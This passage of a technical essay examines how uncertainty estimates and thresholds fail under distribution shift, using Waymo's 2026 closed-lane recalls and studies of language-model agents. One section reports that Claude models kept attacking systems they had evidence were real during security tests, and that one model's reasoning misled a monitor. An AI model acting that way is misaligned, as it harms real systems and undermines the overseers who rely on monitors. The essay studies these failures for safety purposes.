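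Work on classifiers hasn't found a method that is always best either. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new training method and tests it on two sets of corrupted photographs. The method had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most of its competitors at every strength of corruption, but not all of them.

The ranking is harder to judge for recent end-to-end planners. Advani and colleagues' best monitor for the planner VAD was trained on examples of failure, and a new city could change which speeds and turns tend to lead to failures. Ovadia and colleagues' warning about calibration has still held up well. Good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to damaged images, night scenes or fog.

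### What each remedy needs to know

Each remedy for shift depends on some information about the new conditions, and a car may not have it.

| Remedy | What the engineers or the car must know |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Nothing in advance, but the networks must disagree when they are wrong |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | How much more or less common each kind of scene is in the new conditions |
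| Adaptive conformal prediction | The right answer, soon after each prediction |
| Recalibration on new data | Labelled examples of the new conditions, and a way to recognise those conditions on the road |
| Independent monitor | That the shift does not affect the monitor in the same way |
| Narrower operational design domain | Where or when the difficult conditions occur, in terms that the car can check |

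Reweighting lets the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions count for more. Suppose there are 90 daytime scenes and 10 night scenes in the calibration set, but the car will now do half its driving at night. Each daytime scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night scene gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The ten night scenes then carry half the total weight, which makes the result about as uncertain as if there were only 36 equally weighted scenes:

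(Σ*w*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ*w*<sup>2</sup> = 100<sup>2</sup> / 278 = 36

If the calibration set had no night scenes, no weighting could make up for their absence. The method also assumes that a given kind of scene is equally difficult in both conditions, so it can't correct for a camera that has slipped out of alignment.

Taylor and colleagues describe a method by Farinhas and colleagues that gives less weight to calibration examples that are probably unlike the new case, though the weights are often guesses. On artificial data with sudden changes and a target miss rate of 20%, the method reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%. But its formal guarantee includes a penalty for the difference between the old and new conditions, and in practice nobody knows its size.

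Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does not need to know what has changed. It adjusts the error rate *α<sub>t</sub>* that the software uses at each step, depending on whether the last prediction set was wrong:

*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α<sub>t</sub>* + *γ*(*α* − err<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *α* is the target error rate, err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.02, each error lowers *α<sub>t</sub>* by 0.018, which makes the next prediction set larger, and each success raises *α<sub>t</sub>* by 0.002. One error in every ten predictions therefore leaves *α<sub>t</sub>* unchanged overall.

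The method suits motion prediction, because within a few seconds the car's sensors record where the other vehicle went. It suits detection much less well, because a car that misses a pedestrian usually gets no signal that it made an error. The method also controls only the long-run average error rate, so after entering fog, the car has to make several errors before its prediction sets become large enough.

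Recalibration doesn't need much data if the new condition is stable. Under the formula for conformal risk control, certifying a 20% miss rate would take at least 40 labelled images if the detector can never find 18% of the objects. But the car must then select the right threshold for the current condition. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera images. They also tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, its pattern of confidence scores or the detector's internal features, but all three methods failed by criteria they had set in advance.

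Recalibration can also leave a detector inaccurate. Taylor and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression almost halved a detector's calibration error in artificial fog, from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog. The gate can then trigger the fallback at better moments, but it has to do so more often, and the car may still lack a good fallback. Retraining the detector could improve its accuracy, but it would change the scores and make every existing threshold out of date.

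An independent monitor helps if it relies on something the shift doesn't affect. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera, but thick fog can degrade both. For planned roadworks, the best second source may be the road authority's schedule of closures, which doesn't depend on the weather, but it won't include cones a crew put out early or a lane the police have just closed.

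Narrowing the operational design domain removes the need for a good uncertainty estimate in the difficult conditions it excludes. If the car never drives on freeways, engineers don't have to know how its detector fails at freeway roadworks. The car can identify freeways from its map, but rules about weather are harder to apply because someone has to decide when rain counts as heavy.

Waymo used this remedy after its cars had trouble with floods in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). The car had already detected a possible flood, so a better uncertainty estimate might not have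 been enough without a stronger response.

### Waymo and the freeway construction zones of 2026

Waymo also restricted freeway driving three times in 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. Its filing for the first recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers events up to the summer. Press reports on the second recall and statements by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cover the autumn.

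| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has new measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles | New software from 16 June; freeway service begins to resume on 25 June |
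| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more vehicles enter closed lanes | |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Waymo pauses commercial freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles | Permanent remedy still in development |

The cars drove past signs marking entrance ramps as closed in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area. The filing gives two possible causes for the defect. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

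The June software was meant to correct both. According to NHTSA, it improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This response is close to the cautious driving state described earlier, though the filing doesn't mention a confidence score. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June.

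Vehicles kept entering closed lanes in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the November recall documents for the count of eight incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the same documents on the 6 November update, which was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three vehicles entered lanes that a construction crew had coned off.

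The DMV also describes an incident in which three vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the DMV dates this incident to 5 November. It may be a different event from the one on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters for judging the update, because 5 November was before the update and 9 November was after it.

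On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, Rivers writes.

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted it from 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wrote the restriction into Waymo's deployment permit. The restriction also covers driverless testing and will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. The same day, Waymo paused commercial freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A company spokesperson told ABC News that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel.

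Waymo filed the November recall on the 19th. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing software for that problem on 6 November.

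These records show that the cars drove into closed lanes, but they contain no uncertainty values. A car might have assigned a 99% probability to its lane being open, in which case Waymo would need a better estimate. It might have put the chance of a closure at 40% when the threshold for a fallback was 50%, in which case a lower threshold could be enough. Or it might have detected the closure and driven in to avoid a hazard that it rated as worse, in which case the planning was at fault. The records also do not show how closely Waymo's training data resembled these closures. They are strong evidence that the system as a whole failed in these conditions, but they cannot be used to judge how well its uncertainty was calibrated.

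The sequence also shows how hard it is to confirm that a remedy works. If a fleet's cars entered one in every 1,000 closures they met, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of meeting 1,000 closures without entering any. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive closures without an entry, assuming that each was an independent test. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, as three did near Burlingame. Thousands of cars passing one set of cones would therefore provide little more evidence than the first few.

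## Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift: evidence from language models and agents

A car's makers know which images they used to train its detector, so they can count how many show a closed freeway lane. A company that builds an agent on another firm's language model usually can't tell whether a request is new to the model, because the training data is vast and providers rarely disclose it. But the company does know which examples it used to set the gate's threshold, so defining shift as a difference from those examples is more practical.

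Suppose the company set the threshold for its building-access agent on a year of English requests, each for one visitor. Any of these changes could make the threshold unsuitable:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New tool | A new staff directory returns partial matches as well as exact ones |
| Private material | The agent has to edit in-house door-control code unlike anything public |
| Events after training | Two departments merged last month |
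| Another language | Requests arrive in Persian |
| Longer tasks | One request covers 40 visitors |
| Changed wording | A web form replaces free-text messages |
| New model version | The provider replaces the model, and the company keeps the old threshold |

Longer tasks matter partly because agents tend to be overconfident late in a trajectory, as Lin and colleagues found.

It is hard to guess which changes in the input matter most. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. For three of the models, language made a difference of less than five percentage points. Questions with figures were much harder in either language. A company worried about Persian requests might therefore overlook the difficulty of the scanned floor plans attached to them.

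That test measured accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead examined confidence scores, which it calibrated on mathematics problems in some languages and tested on others. The calibration error was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for a method based on agreement between answers. A variant that also used token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when it was transferred between two sets of mathematics problems. A recalibration method that works well on the data it was calibrated on can therefore make a score worse on other data.

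### What recalibration can repair

Suppose half of an agent's answers get a confidence of 80% and the other half 60%, and both figures are accurate on the old tasks. On new tasks, the two groups are right 30% and 10% of the time, so a gate with a 70% threshold accepts answers that are mostly wrong. With some labelled examples, the operator can correct the figures to 30% and 10%. The gate will then reject every answer until the operator finds a better model or a lower-stakes use. If both groups are instead right 20% of the time, no recalibration can separate good answers from bad ones.

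*Agentic Confidence Calibration* measured both kinds of loss, using agents that write and run code to answer questions. Its calibrator estimates the chance of success from 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps. The table compares a calibrator fitted on the new tasks with one fitted on other tasks and used unchanged.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE, fitted on the new tasks | ECE, transferred | AUROC, fitted on the new tasks | AUROC, transferred |
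|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
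| Seven datasets together | GAIA (tasks that need planning and tools) | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

The transferred calibrator ranked HLE answers as well as the one fitted on HLE, but its probability estimates were useless. This is probably because agents get far fewer HLE questions right, so a score that meant a 70% chance of being correct on MMLU-Pro means a much lower chance on HLE. Recalibration could fix this. On GPQA the ranking got worse too, which recalibration can't fix.

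Other transfers worked well. Both MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA require short, fixed answers, and the researchers suggest that the answer format mattered as much as the subject. The calibrator fitted on seven datasets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, although one fitted on GAIA itself ranked answers better. Variety in the calibration data therefore seems to help, at least with calibration error.

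*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same split between calibration and ranking when a correction fitted on one set of factual questions is used on another. On average, the correction lowered the calibration error by 13.9 points but improved the ranking by only 0.24 points. It transferred less well to or from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things.

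The ranking itself can depend on the mix of tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only fixed properties of each programming task reached an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent started. A monitor with a similar score may only be detecting hard tasks. Such a monitor would lose most of its ability to predict failures if a customer's tasks were all about equally hard, even if neither it nor the agent changed.

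A score with a good overall AUROC can also be useless at the start of a task. In a small test for *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, an agent set to always pick its most likely token stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task, so a gate could not have used that score to tell tasks apart before the first action. The agent's AUROC over all steps was still 0.784, close to the 0.793 with random sampling.

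### Methods that transfer well

Several recent methods keep much of their benefit under shift. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. After training on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model was also better calibrated on graduate-level science and trivia questions. On SimpleQA, where all the methods got only about 5% of answers right, another method was better calibrated, but CALIBER ranked answers better. With so few right answers, neither result is very certain.

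*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. Its method had an average calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for ordinary preference training. Label smoothing, which is meant to reduce overconfidence by training a model to leave a little probability for wrong answers, had an error of up to 1.0, the worst possible value.

The training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, which did well on corrupted photographs, also worked on a language model. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on easy science questions and tested it on harder science and common-sense questions, and their method had the lowest calibration error on all three test sets. This is one of the more direct links between the two fields, though neither test involved a car or an agent.

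*ChainUQ* (2026) applied its thresholds and calibrator to new datasets without changing them. In most combinations of model and dataset, it improved both calibration and ranking compared with isotonic regression, the recalibration method from the driving tests. This shows that ChainUQ transfers better than isotonic regression, but not how much its own performance fell on the new datasets. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.71 between how badly isotonic regression ranked a dataset's answers and how much ChainUQ improved the ranking. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a worse ranking from isotonic regression leaves more room for improvement.

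### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

A classifier that reads a model's internal values can learn signs of error that never appear in the text, but it can also learn quirks of its training questions. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to such classifiers on seven datasets. They tested each classifier on its training dataset, another dataset with the same answer format, and datasets with a different format.

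The raw internal values were among the best inputs on familiar questions but lost much of their lead on new ones, especially when the answer format changed. Simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, held up better. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. An operator who picks a classifier by its score on familiar questions may therefore pick one that performs poorly in deployment.

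Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance. For many companies, labelling a few hundred of their own cases is probably easier than finding a classifier that works everywhere. Recalibration in the driving tests also needed few labelled images if the new condition was stable.

### A conformal threshold when questions get harder

A threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the model and each type of question stay the same. Suppose a gate's accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions, 8% on medium ones and 20% on hard ones. If the accepted answers are split equally among the three types, the overall error rate is 10%. If half are to hard questions, a third to medium ones and a sixth to easy ones, it rises to 13%.

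Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a change of this size in the mix in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used conformal risk control to choose a threshold for science questions, so that at most 10% of accepted answers should be wrong. The guarantee allows the error rate to exceed this limit in 5% of trials.

| Model | Trials over the limit, same mix | Trials over the limit, more hard questions | With a threshold for each difficulty level |
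|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The table makes the failure look worse than it was. Qwen's average error rate after the shift was 9.9%, so many of the failed trials must have gone only slightly over the limit. But the operator set that limit to be confident of staying below it.

Salem and colleagues first measured difficulty using the model's own uncertainty score, which might have made a threshold on that score fail by construction, so they repeated the test with difficulty scores from a different model. The single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

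A separate threshold for each difficulty level worked for two of the three models, much as separate thresholds for each type of weather worked for a car's detector. The drawback for the language models was unanswered questions rather than false alarms. With a stricter version that guarantees the limit for all groups at once, Qwen answered 48% of questions, compared with 85% with a single threshold. On a harder set of questions, the models answered almost none.

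### Errors that a model repeats every time

Sampling agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. If the model names the wrong Alice with 99% probability on each sample, there is an 86% chance that 15 samples will all name her. More samples would estimate the 99% more precisely but would provide no information about which Alice the user meant.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. They tested how well several methods could tell right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

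| Method | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability that the answer is "True" | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Activation classifier, trained on the same set of questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Activation classifier, trained on the other set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. Every repeated error has perfect agreement, while some right answers don't, so the errors look at least as safe as the right answers. Every other method also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative. Shift had a larger effect on repeated errors too. Training the classifier on the other set of questions lowered its AUROC by 0.06 for repeated errors and by 0.02 for the rest.

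Consistency can even be a warning sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for differences in benchmark scores.

A second model can help because models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding the second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the classifier was trained on the other set of questions. Of the methods in these experiments, this is the closest to checking a camera against a lidar. But if both models read the same outdated staff directory, they can still both choose the wrong Alice.

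### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while errors that repeated across samples were about as common or slightly more common.

Suppose a small model gives 100 answers with 40 errors, of which 30 vary between samples and 10 repeat. A larger model makes 10 of each, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but checking whether samples agree now misses half of the errors instead of a quarter. The larger model is still the better choice, though the operator can rely less on sampling to find its mistakes.

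The strongest current models still get some questions right on some tries or variants and wrong on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each solved every group at least once. Their scores averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants.

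A model with 97% accuracy might always fail the same three questions in every 100, or it might fail each question 3% of the time at random. Asking again helps only in the second case. Since the five best models solved every group at least once, a gate that asks again in different words should catch some of their errors. Kelly and colleagues didn't test such a gate. They also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so an operator can't use their results to estimate how often a model will fail at an ordinary job.

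Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If an agent that works from screenshots misreads the screen, it can reason for longer and still start from the wrong facts.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also weaken an uncertainty estimate without making the answers worse. When Srey and colleagues asked models for a one-sentence explanation, the activation classifiers were usually worse at detecting errors than when the models answered directly. Long explanations partly reversed this decline. In mathematics, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the classifier. Developers should therefore retest the gate after adding "explain briefly" to a prompt.

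### A new model behind an old threshold

Some changes come from the provider, on a date the operator doesn't choose. Many automated systems use a model to score work, then accept or reject it at a fixed threshold. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied models that score research proposals. They replaced three open models with their successors and kept everything else the same.

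| Upgrade | Change in average score, standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a sensible, specific explanation for each one, so a person who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model scored code normally.

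Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways that scores can change with a new model. If all scores rise or fall together, the operator can recalibrate. If their order changes, the operator has to score everything again. If the scores no longer vary, the operator shouldn't use the new model for that job. Recalibration corrected the averages but explained less than 8% of the differences between individual proposals. About 200 test calls were enough to identify which kind of change had happened.

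Operators can also compare decisions directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a system should answer or escalate, suggests running a fixed set of requests through both versions and calculating

*D* = P(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*x*))

where *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as act, abstain or escalate. If 40 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, *D* is 4%, and someone should look at those 40. But if the old version unlocks the door for one Alice and the new version unlocks it for another, both count as "act" and *D* doesn't change.

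*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence only weakly identified the mathematics and programming questions that the old model had answered correctly and the new one got wrong, so confidence is not a substitute for this comparison.

A separate monitor can have the same problem when the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) uses a predictor to stop a coding agent's run once the predictor's confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on some of ten agents and applied it to the others, using 4,989 trajectories on the same 500 tasks.

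Most new agents caused only small errors. When Cao applied the same predictor to two new agents, the median difference between their calibration errors was 1.8 percentage points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. But the predictor was consistently too confident for two agents, by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini and about 11 points when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao could not reproduce either error on a second benchmark, where the predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. An old threshold may therefore suit most new agents but fail for one, and the average error can't be used to identify that agent.

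### When the simulation turned out to be real

Agents also rely on assumptions from their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions against real systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, but most continued.

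The assumption that the systems were simulated worked like the boundary of a car's operational design domain. Attacking them was acceptable only if it held, so evidence that they were real should have triggered a fallback. Under the earlier decision rule, even a sincere belief that they were simulated would not have been enough to justify continuing. If harming a real system is 1,000 times as bad as stopping the exercise, the agent should stop unless the chance that the system is real is below one in 1,000.

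In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its assessment in September and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs.

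Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see what would have made the models stop. The gate failed in a different place for each model:

- Claude Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made it acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better uncertainty estimate alone would probably not have been enough.
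- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task but couldn't. It seems to have lacked a working fallback, though Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely.

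When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single tool results without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to conclude, correctly, that the system was real. This suggests having a copy that has not spent hours on the task check whether the agent's assumptions still hold. A monitor that reads the whole transcript can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

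Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the test was simulated.

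### Open tasks and bounded operating conditions

Much of this evidence matches the driving results. In both fields, models that are well calibrated on familiar data are often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, and the most useful check on a model is one that makes different mistakes from it.

The main difference between cars and language model agents is how fully engineers can list the operating conditions in advance. Carmakers can divide these conditions by road type, weather and time of day, and test each combination. An agent with 20 tools can make 3.2 million different sequences of five calls, even without counting differences in the arguments. Users can also ask for things that nobody tested. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't predict the incidents because Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

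The difference is one of degree, because a list of road types doesn't cover every arrangement of traffic cones. But Waymo could stop using freeways when its cars kept entering closed lanes, and still run a taxi service. A company can't exclude "ambiguous requests" from an agent's work in the same way, because software would first have to recognise them.

It can restrict what the agent can do. The building-access agent could be allowed to open only the delivery entrance, for one day at a time, and only for requests that include an employee number. Ordinary software can enforce all three limits, however confident the model is. These limits reduce the harm from an unfamiliar request without anyone having to predict it.

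Such limits have to exist outside the prompt. The models in Anthropic's tests had only been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test systems would have prevented the incidents. The software that runs an agent could try to reach an outside address before the task begins and stop the task from starting if it connects, just as a level 3 or 4 car monitors the boundary of its domain.

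To investigate an agent's failure, Anthropic could return the model to the same point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence and run it again. Outsiders cannot run a comparable test on Waymo's closed-lane failures. But a rerun is still a simulation, and a model that detects this may behave differently than it would when connected to a real system.
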